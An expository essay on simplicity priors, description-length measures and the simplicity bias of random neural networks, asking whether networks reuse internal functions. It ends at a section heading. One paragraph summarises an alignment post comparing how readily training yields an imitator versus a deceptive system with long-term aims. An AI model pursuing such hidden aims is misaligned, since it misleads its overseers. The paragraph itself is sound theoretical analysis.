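# Simplicity Priors and Reusable Internal Functions in Neural Networks

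## What it would mean for a network to store and call functions

A neural network is a computing system whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the system does its task well, and nobody writes out the steps the trained network follows. People who try to predict those steps often borrow two ideas from programming. The first is that training favours short procedures over long ones. The second is that a procedure stays short by storing a set of steps once and using it in several places. Either idea could hold for neural networks without the other.

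The saving is easy to see in ordinary code. This Python program tests whether three years are leap years:

```
def leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
print(leap(1900), leap(2000), leap(2028))
```

The sign `%` gives the remainder after a division, so a leap year is one that divides by 4 and either does not divide by 100 or divides by 400. The first two lines define a function called `leap`. The last line calls it three times, each time with a different year. A second program does without the definition and spells out the test for each year:

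```
print(1900 % 4 == 0 and (1900 % 100 != 0 or 1900 % 400 == 0),
      2000 % 4 == 0 and (2000 % 100 != 0 or 2000 % 400 == 0),
      2028 % 4 == 0 and (2028 % 100 != 0 or 2028 % 400 == 0))
```

Both programs print False, True, True. Without line breaks, the first takes 109 characters and the second 183. At eight bits a character, that makes 872 bits and 1,464 bits. These figures are description lengths, the number of bits it takes to write something down in a fixed language. Each further year adds 12 characters to the first program and 61 to the second. With only one year to test, the program with the definition is longer (85 characters against 61), because the definition itself takes up characters and shortens the program only when it is used repeatedly.

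An internal function in a neural network would be the counterpart of `leap`. The weights would store the computation once, and it would take varying inputs and produce outputs that later computations use. A call is one use of the function, in which one part of the network has to supply the input and another has to pick up the result. Python passes inputs and results automatically, but a network has to do this with the same weights that do the rest of its computation.

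### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A network's weights are organized in layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each unit that produces an output number is called a neuron. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs. One run from input to final output is called a forward pass. In a feedforward network, every layer has its own weights and runs once per pass, in order.

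Most current language models are transformers, a feedforward design that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each position. Neither part overwrites the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, give the rule, which in words is:

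stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, the stream holds the sum of the original input and everything earlier components have added. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), every neuron and every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) reads from this stream and writes its result back for later components.

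A call would also have to pass through the stream. An earlier part would write the year into the stream in a form the leap-year weights respond to, those weights would add their result, and a later part would read it. This design makes parallel calls much easier than nested ones. An MLP applies the same weights at every token position, so if a sentence names a year in three places, one stored test can check all three within a single layer. To compute f(f(x)), however, the network needs the result of the first call before it can begin the second, and by the time that result exists, the layer that computed it has already run.

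### What training leaves open

Training starts from random weights. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, may run for millions of steps. It pushes the network to agree with the examples, but many different rules can agree with the same examples.

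Suppose a network trains on the years from 1901 to 2099. In that range the full leap-year rule and the cruder rule `y % 4 == 0` give the same answer for every year. They first disagree in 2100, which the cruder rule wrongly counts as a leap year. The data cannot decide between the two, so whatever decides was there before the data: a prior, meaning the probability that a learner gives to each possibility in advance. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write D for the data and f for a candidate rule; then

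P(f | D) ∝ P(D | f) × P(f)

where P(f) is the prior. If two rules both fit the data perfectly, P(D | f) is the same for both, and the odds between them after training equal the odds before it.

A simplicity prior favours simple functions over complex ones, and it means little without a measure of simplicity. Such a prior can help a learner generalise, but it does not guarantee the right answer. For example, the crude leap-year rule takes 10 characters of Python and the full rule takes 45, so a learner that measures simplicity by code length would settle on the crude rule and wrongly classify 2100 as a leap year.

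A function also differs from the algorithm that computes it. Here, "function" alone has its mathematical meaning, the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, while an algorithm is the procedure that produces the outputs. The two leap-year programs compute the same function, and a long enough printed list of leap years would too. "Internal function" always means a stored piece of computation.

The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes small transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after division by 113). Early in training, the network memorises the sums it has seen in something like a lookup table. Much later, it switches to a trigonometric method that places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Both solutions fit the training sums, but they differ on other sums, so they are different functions. A complete table of all 12,769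 possible sums, however, would compute the same function as the trigonometric method, so no test of the outputs could tell the two apart.

Barez and colleagues separate behavioural study, which compares a model's inputs with its outputs without looking inside it, from mechanistic study, which examines its weights and activations. Whether a network calls a stored function is a mechanistic question. Evidence that networks tend to learn simple functions does not settle it, because a network could compute a very simple function with three copies of the same machinery.

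### Reuse, sharing and clustering

Researchers use "modularity" for at least three properties, of which only reuse matches the three calls to `leap`. Reuse means that the network stores one function and applies it repeatedly to different inputs. Sharing means that one part of the network contributes to several tasks. Clustering means that the weights fall into groups, with many strong connections inside each group and few between groups.

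Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested directly for reuse. They trained small networks to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100, with separate input and output neurons for each pair. They then froze the weights and searched for the subset that a network needed for the first sum alone. Deleting that subset cut feedforward networks' accuracy on the first sum to 20%, but they still got the second sum right 94% of the time. In LSTMs, which apply the same weights at every time step, the figures were 2% and 100%. The networks had in effect learned addition separately for each pair instead of reusing one addition function.

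The set-up does discourage reuse, since separate inputs and outputs give the two sums different weights at both ends of the network. A feedforward network also cannot compute both sums with the same weights at once, so the experimenters gave it one pair at a time when they looked for shared weights. The LSTM result is harder to attribute to the set-up, because an LSTM could have used the same adder for one pair and then the other. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing, which means bringing the right numbers to the adder. Routing ought to be easier than learning to add, but in a standard network the same weights must do both, and nothing in training encourages the network to separate them.

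Sharing is much easier to find than function calls. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the neurons that detect edges feed the detection of wheels, faces and buildings, and *Deep learning as program synthesis* cites this as a sign that networks build from reusable parts. In a sense they do, but an edge detector resembles a variable that many lines of a program read more than a function that many lines call. It computes its output from the image, and later neurons can use that output but don't give the detector new inputs. Shared weights also don't necessarily indicate a shared operation. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply using the same input and output neurons, the two operations shared more weights in the outer layers than in the middle ones. Across both experiments, sharing tracked the position of the inputs and outputs more than the similarity of the operations.

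*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measures how well a network's neurons separate into groups, using only the weights and ignoring what the groups compute. It treats the network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link. It divides the neurons into groups, then divides the total strength of the links leaving each group by the total strength of all links at that group's neurons. The score is the sum of these fractions, and a low score means the groups are well separated.

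Parts of a network can be wired mostly separately and still not specialise in different tasks. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two blocks of 25 neurons, gave each block its own handwritten digit to recognise, and varied the share of possible connections between the blocks. A network with about a tenth of those connections is highly modular by the standard score, but its blocks specialised only weakly. They specialised strongly when almost no connections remained.

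A network can also handle two tasks separately without using a separate group of neurons for each. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for pairs of components such that removing one harms only task A and removing the other harms only task B. In one type of recurrent network, the separation score was 0.00 when the components had to be sets of neurons, but rose to 0.37 or 0.47 when they could be combinations of neurons, depending on how freely the neurons could combine. A finding that a network is not modular may therefore reflect the choice of units. Even the higher scores measure only how separable the machinery for two different tasks is, which leaves open whether the network ever calls the same piece of machinery from more than one place.

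### Three conditions for internal calls

*How complex are myopic imitators?* (2022), an AI alignment post by Vivek Hebbar, asks whether training would more readily produce a system that merely imitates people or a deceptive one with long-term aims. Hebbar answers by comparing the lengths of the internal programs that each would need. The comparison treats a network's knowledge as a library of functions that new algorithms can call by name. According to Hebbar, the existence of such a library depends on three conditions. The network's internal programs must be highly efficient in description length. The architecture must allow programs to be built from function calls without much redundancy. Finally, the simplicity that training favours must be Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that does the job.

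The standard for short programs is strict. Hebbar assumes that a procedure run ten times in parallel counts only once toward the network's description length, plus the few bits needed to express "do this ten times", and that any part of the network can call any other. A network could meet this standard by carrying a whole programming-language interpreter in its weights. Hebbar sets aside the question of whether gradient descent could ever find such a network.

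An architecture that allows calls may not be enough either. The LSTMs could have run one adder twice, but training produced two adders.

Hebbar does not think that real networks meet the standard. He is "quite confident" that the assumptions as a set do not apply to the deep learning systems of the time, which seemed to run more on "circuits and interpolation" than on programs of this kind, and he offers the analysis as a limiting case. *Deep learning as program synthesis* takes a more hopeful view. It proposes that deep learning works because training searches for simple programs made of small parts. In this account, the architecture is a blank grid of components, and the weights configure it as a particular machine. The essay concedes that clean examples are rare and attributes this to the tools researchers have for reading networks. That may be right, but a program made of small parts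 can contain many copies of the same part, so the hypothesis could be true of networks that never call a function.

The condition about Kolmogorov complexity is the easiest to overlook. In Python, the second and third uses of `leap` add only 12 characters each. Defining the function once saves nothing when we count logic gates, because every use needs its own copy of the hardware, so using it three times takes three times as many gates as using it once.

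## What counts as simple, and what each measure charges for repetition

A larger example than the leap-year test shows how much program length and circuit size can differ. Suppose a subroutine takes in a block of bits and returns another block of the same size. Its shortest program is 10,000 bits long, its smallest circuit has 10,000 logic gates, and it runs in 10,000 steps. A longer task applies the subroutine 16 times, feeding each result into the next application. DES, an American encryption standard from 1977, similarly puts each block of data through the same scrambling step 16 times, with a different part of the key each time. The figures below assume that the repeated task has no shortcut, unlike adding 3 sixteen times, which is the same as adding 48.

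### Program length

For a string of bits x, *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs x, as

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where U is a universal machine (one that can run any program) and |p| is the length of program p in bits. The definition extends to functions. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, take the shortest code h for which U(h, x) equals f(x) on every input x. One can also write out the function's truth table, a string that lists its output for every input, and look for the shortest program that prints the string.

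Repetition adds very little to complexity by this measure. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) gives the example of a string made of n copies of 01, which needs only about log2(n) extra bits as n grows. Similarly, a program that runs the subroutine 16 times needs 4 more bits for the number 16, plus a small fixed number for the loop instruction. Sixteen unrelated subroutines of the same length would take about 160,000 bits.

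K depends on the choice of machine, but only up to a point. According to the invariance theorem, any two universal machines U and V have a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every string x. The constant comes from an interpreter. A program for V will run on U if we put an interpreter for V in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the program is. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with LISP and Python: the constant between them may be large, but it stops mattering once the strings are long enough.

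No algorithm can compute K for every string. The length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x), but there is generally no way to rule out a shorter program.

### Running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. Levin's Kt, due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log2 t(p, x) }

where t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to output x. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one more bit of code. In the example, the time for one input rises from 10,000 steps to 160,000, which adds 4 bits. Other exchange rates are possible. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) treats K and Kt as two points on a continuum of measures that weight program length and log running time differently.

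A speed prior turns this kind of measure into a probability. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proposes a version in which each program that outputs x adds 2^(−|p|) / t to the probability of x, so a program that takes 16 times as long counts for a sixteenth as much. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior, each program adds roughly 2^(−2|p|) / t, which makes each bit of code weigh twice as much against time. A stored function keeps nearly all of its advantage under both versions, because running it 16 times instead of once lowers the probability only as much as a few extra bits of code would, whereas every unrelated subroutine adds at least 10,000 bits.

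A stricter measure, KT, adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) defines it for a truth table as the smallest possible value of |d| + T, where d is a description of the table and T is the time a machine needs to work out any single entry from d. The example's KT is about 20,000 for one use and 170,000 for 16. Counting the full running time brings KT, which is based on programs, close to circuit size, which is based on hardware. Eric Allender and colleagues proved that the two bound each other by fixed polynomials. In particular, a function of m input bits with a KT of κ has a circuit of at most κ²(κ² + m) gates, up to a constant factor.

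### Gates

A Boolean circuit is an acyclic network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which each gate has at most two inputs. It also describes circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough, as a discrete analogue of neural networks.

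A circuit has no cycles, so each gate computes only once per input. Its output can feed any number of later gates, so a circuit can compute an intermediate value once and use it in many places, as an image classifier does with the outputs of its edge detectors. But the circuit cannot run the same gates again on a second value, so the 16 applications need 160,000 gates, as many as 16 unrelated subroutines of the same size would.

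To compare gates with bits, we can write the circuit as a list of gates. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, counts at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, since each gate is one of three types and takes its inputs from at most two of T places. The list therefore needs at most T log2(3T²) bits, which is about 282,000 bits for one copy of the subroutine and 5.8 million for 16. The list grows 20-fold while the circuit grows 16-fold, because each connection takes more bits to specify in a larger circuit.

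### Patterns and smoothness in the output

Lempel-Ziv complexity is a common stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity because a computer can calculate it quickly. *A Survey on Complexity Measures of Pseudo-Random Sequences* (2024) defines it as the number of blocks produced by reading a string from left to right and ending a block whenever a new pattern appears. The string 010101… splits into three blocks, 0, 1 and the rest, because the rest only copies what came before. Experiments on networks with random weights rely on measures of this kind. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) states its bound in terms of an approximate Kolmogorov complexity.

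The approximation can fail badly. The digits of π have a short program, yet *Lempel-Zip Complexity Reference* (2017) warns that a Lempel-Ziv compressor will hardly shrink them. *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (2013) found that the binary digits of π, the square root of 2 and the golden ratio had Lempel-Ziv complexities indistinguishable from that of a random sequence. According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), Paul Vitányi argues that natural data rarely contain hidden regularities like those of π, so everyday compressors should come close to the true complexity. That is plausible for data from simple processes but much less so for data from a powerful computer. A good cipher such as DES, for example, leaves no repeated text for a compressor to find. Calling one function 16 times lowers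 Lempel-Ziv complexity only if the calls leave a visible pattern in the results.

Smoothness is a different kind of simplicity altogether. The sensitivity of a Boolean function at a given input is the number of single-bit changes that would alter its output. For functions of real numbers, the usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

holds for all x and y. When functions run in sequence, their Lipschitz constants multiply to give an upper bound for the whole. A step with L = 2, applied 16 times, can magnify a small difference by up to 2^16, or 65,536. With L = 1/2, the same 16 steps shrink it by at least that factor. Sixteen different functions with the same constants would give the same bounds, so smoothness offers no discount for reuse either.

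Jacot calls computability and smoothness essentially "orthogonal" in high dimensions. A function can have a very short program and still be as sensitive as possible to changes in its input. Parity, which returns 1 when the number of ones in the input is odd, changes its output whenever any single bit changes. A step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, needs very few gates but has no finite Lipschitz constant. Conversely, typical smooth functions of many variables need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

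### Counting the data as well

The measures so far rate a function on its own. Two-part minimum description length, or MDL, adds the cost of describing the data with its help. The best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down H, and L(D | H) is the number needed to write down the data once H is known. If H gives the data probability p, the second part takes about log2(1/p) bits. Pinon and colleagues use a version in which the hypothesis must fit every example, so the second part is zero and the learner simply picks the shortest hypothesis that fits.

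The two leap-year rules show the tradeoff between a shorter rule and a shorter list of exceptions. At eight bits a character, the crude rule takes 80 bits and the full rule 360. The crude rule gets 3 years wrong in every 400, and naming one exception among N years takes about log2(N) bits. Over 400 years, the exceptions add about 26 bits, so the crude rule's total is about 106 bits, still less than 360. The full rule gives a shorter total only after about 3,200 years of data, when the list of exceptions takes as many bits as the extra code.

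MDL requires a language for describing hypotheses, and the choice of language determines how much repetition adds to the description length. A program can define a subroutine once, so each further use adds only a short call, while a list of gates has to include every copy in full.

### Sixteen uses compared

The table compares the repeated subroutine with 16 unrelated subroutines of the same size. The program figures exclude the fixed overhead of the loop instruction.

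| Measure | One use | Same subroutine 16 times | 16 unrelated subroutines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length (bits) | 10,000 | 10,004 | 160,000 |
| Levin's Kt (bits) | 10,013 | 10,021 | 160,017 |
| KT (bits plus steps) | 20,000 | 170,004 | 320,000 |
| Circuit size (gates) | 10,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Gate list (bits, at most) | 282,000 | 5.8 million | 5.8 million |
| Running time (steps) | 10,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
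| Lipschitz bound, if L = 2 | 2 | 65,536 | 65,536 |

Storing a function once, instead of repeating it, reduces program length and Kt by almost the full length of the extra copies. It also reduces KT, but KT still includes running time, which storing the function does not shorten. For the other measures in the table, the last two columns are identical. Under a prior that gives each program probability 2^(−length), the repeated task is about 2^150,000 times as probable as any particular sequence of 16 unrelated subroutines. Under a prior that depends only on circuit size, the two are equally probable.

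### When a short program needs a large circuit

A small circuit always gives a short program, which consists of the list of gates and a fixed piece of code that evaluates such lists. But a short program does not always give a small circuit, because the program may run for a very long time. If a fixed program takes t steps, a circuit of about t log t gates is enough, by a classical result that Pinon and colleagues use.

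This explains Jacot's remark that choosing the smallest circuit works poorly where running time far exceeds description length. The subroutine's length and running time are both 10,000 after one use. After a million uses, the program is about 10,020 bits long, while the circuit has 10 billion gates. Jacot still regards small circuits as a good substitute for short programs in many tasks, because a function built from simple stages needs only about the sum of their gates. Choosing small circuits therefore preserves much of the ability to learn hierarchical structure. A computer can also find the smallest circuit by brute force, whereas K is uncomputable. Jacot's theorems about weight norms concern circuits for this reason.

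Pinon and colleagues calculate how much the choice between programs and circuits can reduce the data a learner needs. In their set-up, an unknown function maps n bits to one bit, and a learner sees m random examples and picks the shortest description that fits them all. One learner describes functions as programs for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and another describes them as circuits. Every result for circuits also holds for plain feedforward networks that never repeat a weight, because circuit and network descriptions differ in length only by a constant factor.

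Either learner gets an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

m = (a₁/ε) [log(1/δ) + |f| + a₂]

examples, where |f| is the description length of the true function in that learner's language and a₁ and a₂ are constants. The proof is a counting argument. Fewer than 2^(|f|+1) hypotheses are as short as the true one, and any hypothesis that errs more often than ε has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting all m examples. With enough examples, probably none of the bad ones survives. For one use of the subroutine, the gate list is about 28 times as long as the program, and for 16 uses it is about 580 times as long. The number of examples that guarantees success grows in about the same proportion, although a learner may manage with fewer.

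The largest possible reduction in examples depends on how long programs may run. With no practical time limit, the program learner can need fewer examples by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2^n/n. Pinon and colleagues prove this with a program that searches the functions of n bits until it finds one that no small circuit can approximate, then computes that function. The program has a fixed length, but it runs so slowly that, as they acknowledge, the result has limited practical scope.

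If programs must finish in polynomial time, the saving can still grow almost in proportion to n. The proof uses parity, which one short program computes for inputs of any length, so the program learner needs a constant number of examples. A circuit for parity has to connect to all n inputs. With too few examples, the smallest circuit that fits them leaves out at least one input and therefore gets parity right exactly half the time. For programs that run within about n^c steps, the largest saving the standard guarantee can establish is about n^c log² n. Pinon and colleagues leave open whether the saving can grow faster than in proportion to n. If it cannot, then P ≠ NP, which means that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

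Conversely, any guarantee for circuits also holds for programs, up to a constant factor. All these results assume a learner that always finds the shortest description, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. They also exclude recurrent and convolutional networks, which reuse weights and so fall between circuits and programs.

### Simple in which language?

The invariance theorem limits how much two languages can differ in the complexity they assign to a string, but the limit can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make any chosen string simple by taking an existing language and reserving one very short program that outputs the string. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts that Andrey Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not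 tens of thousands, but the theorem does not define "reasonable". A difference of 10,000 bits would be larger than the whole subroutine in the example.

In the leap-year test, the choice of language can change what a learner predicts. Python's standard library includes the full rule as `calendar.isleap`. Importing and calling it takes 34 characters, while writing the rule out takes 45, but the crude rule is shorter than both. In a language with a one-character operator for leap years, the full rule would be shorter than the crude one, and a learner that preferred short code in that language would classify 2100 correctly.

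*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states the general objection that every prior is a simplicity prior in some language. For any prior ν, a suitable code gives each possibility x a codeword of about log2(1/ν(x)) bits, so the most probable possibilities have the shortest codewords. "Simplicity" could then become "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have".

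Their example uses functions that take a whole number from 0 to 18 and return another. Suppose we see that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these three values, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess

f₁(x) = x

which predicts 0. But

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) (mod 19)

fits just as well and predicts 9. Statistical learning theory recommends choosing from a small class of functions, to avoid overfitting. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a class of 361 functions that includes f₁. The functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ form another class of 361, and it includes f₂. The second class feels contrived, but nothing in its size makes it worse. A preference for polynomials of low degree would favour f₁, yet it would do badly on other functions that seem simple, such as rounding down to a multiple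 of ten.

Appealing to experience does not solve the problem, because generalising from past problems to the next one is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a population of creatures that each compute one fixed function and survive each day only if their output is right. If all functions are equally common at the start, the creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

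### Accessibility instead of absolute simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by abandoning an absolute notion of simplicity and ranking hypotheses by accessibility, meaning how short a pointer leads to a hypothesis from the learner's information vantage point. This vantage point is a universal computer together with everything the learner already has access to, written as a string q. For one reader, the shortest pointer to the text of *Hamlet* may be a compressed file, while a reader who owns the play may need only the title. The choice of language then matters much less, because if a better language is available, q contains an interpreter for it.

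The method they apply from this vantage point is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It predicts with all programs at once and gives more weight to shorter ones:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, one compares M for the two possible continuations. In the new version, M^q, the programs can also look things up in q. Ebtekar and colleagues measure a predictor's loss as log2(1/P), where P is the probability it gave to the data that actually occurred. Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor:

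loss of M^q − loss of rival ≤ I + constant

where I is the information about the data that the rival's code contains and q lacks. A second theorem shows that no small program can create such information, even with random numbers to draw on. A rival can therefore do much better than M^q only if part of the answer was in its code from the start.

This breaks the tie between f₁ and f₂. From an ordinary vantage point, it is easy to write a program that picks f₁ given only f(4) = 4. A program that picks f₂ from that one example would have to contain information equivalent to all three examples.

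This reply is better than the appeal to simplicity because a learner's vantage point is a fact about the learner, whereas anyone can choose a preferred language. It does not show that accessible hypotheses are more likely to be true. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that M^q may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. M^q is also uncomputable. For any computable predictor, there is another, about equally fast, that confidently predicts the opposite and can outperform it by an unlimited margin. The theory does not penalize running time, so it is at the extreme where reusing a stored function adds the least complexity.

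Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter defended the view in 2011 that Solomonoff induction is the "gold standard" for learning from data. Other philosophers and theorists reject it, and Ebtekar and colleagues name McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg as critics. They also put Sterkenburg's question to those who explain the success of deep learning by the low complexity of real-world data: low relative to what, and why?

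For a neural network, the answer depends on what counts as q. If the network has already trained on other data, q may include its existing weights. Reusing a function stored there could add very little complexity, if the network has some way to call it. An untrained network has only its architecture and the distribution of its starting weights. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that wide feedforward networks with random weights disproportionately compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They leave open whether this bias extends to short programs in general.

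## Which functions random weights favour

An untrained network already computes a function, because any setting of its weights maps each input to an output. For example, a single neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, could output 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. If both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, there is a 1/4 chance that both are positive, and the neuron computes "x₁ or x₂". There is also a 1/4 chance that both are negative, and the neuron always outputs 0. When the signs differ, the weight with the larger magnitude determines the output for inputs that are both 1. This gives four more functions ("x₁", "x₂", "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁"), each with probability 1/8. The neuron never computes the other ten functions of two bits.

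Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave this relation its name. The parameter-function map takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function f_θ that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function, so random weights give each function a probability:

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

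Here p(θ) is the distribution of the starting weights, and the bracket equals 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. P(f), the volume of f, is the share of weight space that computes f. In the example, "x₁ or x₂" has volume 1/4 and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" has volume 0.

Volume matters for trained networks if training behaves roughly like a random draw from all the weight settings that fit the data. P(f) is then the prior in Bayes' rule, and the odds between two functions that both fit the data equal the ratio of their volumes.

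### Lopsided functions

Let t be the number of inputs that a function maps to 1. In the example, t is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/4 each. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that the same holds for a neuron with any number of inputs n and no threshold:

P(t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2^n − 1

The weights can have any distribution that stays the same when the sign of a weight flips. In the proof, the sizes of the weights are drawn first and their signs afterwards. Whatever the sizes, each of the 2^n patterns of signs gives a different t, and all the patterns are equally likely.

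An even spread over t strongly favours individual functions with an extreme t, because there are far fewer of them than functions with a middling t. With seven inputs, only one function maps everything to 0, and it has a volume of 1/128. The neuron can compute seven functions with t = 1, so these average 1/896 each. At each value of t where the inputs split nearly evenly, many more functions share the 1/128, so their average volume is much smaller.

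Entropy measures how even the split is. If p is the fraction of inputs that f maps to 1, then

H(f) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split. Random weights therefore favour individual functions with low entropy. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues also proved that, in infinitely wide networks, the bias grows with each added layer of ReLU neurons (neurons that replace negative values with zero).

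Low entropy guarantees a fairly short logical formula, with fewer than 2n × min(t, 2^n − t) connectives. For example, a seven-input function with a single 1 needs fewer than 14. But simple functions can also have high entropy. If the outputs alternate 0101… down the truth table, their entropy is at its maximum, yet a very short program can generate them. In the experiments, simple functions tended to be more common than others with the same t. This additional bias depended on the shape of the weight distribution, but the theorem about t does not.

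### The simplicity-bias bound

A more general result comes from the work of Dingle, Camargo and Louis on input–output maps. Applied to networks, it is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃(f) is a computable estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the ceiling on a function's volume by a constant factor.

The reasoning behind the bound is a coding argument. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can, in principle, work out the probability of every function and give each one a codeword of about log2(1/P(f)) bits. A program for f then needs only the codeword and a description of the network, so

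K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + K(network) + constant

Rearranging this gives an upper bound on P(f) that halves with each extra bit of K(f). The practical version replaces K with an estimate and fits a and b.

Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for the practical version:

- The map must take few bits to describe compared with the functions it produces.
- There must be many more weight settings than functions.
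- The number of functions must be large.
- The map must be nonlinear.
- The map must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which mislead practical estimators.

They consider the condition on pseudorandom outputs the least understood. The condition on description length holds for large problems, because the description of the network grows only with the logarithm of n, while a typical function of n input bits takes 2^n bits to write down. That condition is doubtful in their main experiment, where the functions have seven input bits and therefore truth tables of 128 bits. A Python program of that length has 16 characters, too few to describe a network and evaluate it.

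Mingard, Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the bound has been rigorously proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when K(f) is large enough. Why the estimates work in small systems has not been fully explained. The bound also presupposes that some functions are more common than others, but doesn't prove it, since a map that made all functions equally likely would satisfy the bound too. The theorem about t proves that this bias exists.

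### Counting functions in random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the bound on networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them. They sampled up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

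If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. Instead, the function of rank r had a probability of about

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128)

which gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. The choice of weight distribution made very little difference. Extended to the rarest function, the formula implies that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10 billion samples cannot reveal probabilities far below one in 10 billion.

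Each function was written as a string of 128 outputs. Its estimated complexity was the number of Lempel-Ziv blocks in the string, averaged over forward and backward readings and multiplied by log2(128), which is 7. Every function with a high probability had low complexity on this scale. Probability also correlated with the size of the shortest logical formula for the function and with two measures of sensitivity to changes in the input.

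They found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, on 1,000 photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. They estimated probabilities by treating the network as infinitely wide, which turns the distribution over functions into a Gaussian process, a generalised bell curve that a computer can work with directly. For this test, they measured complexity by estimating how densely the boundaries between categories are packed.

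Volume also limits how badly a learner can generalise. Let P(U) be the total volume of all the functions that fit m training examples. If a learner picks among these functions in proportion to volume, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error rate ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Valle Pérez and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10,000 images sorted into two classes, so that guessing would be wrong half the time. For handwritten digits, the formula gave an upper limit of 13.4% on the error, and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the limit was 48.5% and the actual error was 32.0%. As they randomised more of the labels, P(U) fell by many orders of magnitude, and both the limit and the actual error rose. Rules that fit real labels therefore occupy far more of weight space than rules that fit random ones.

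### Weakening the bias

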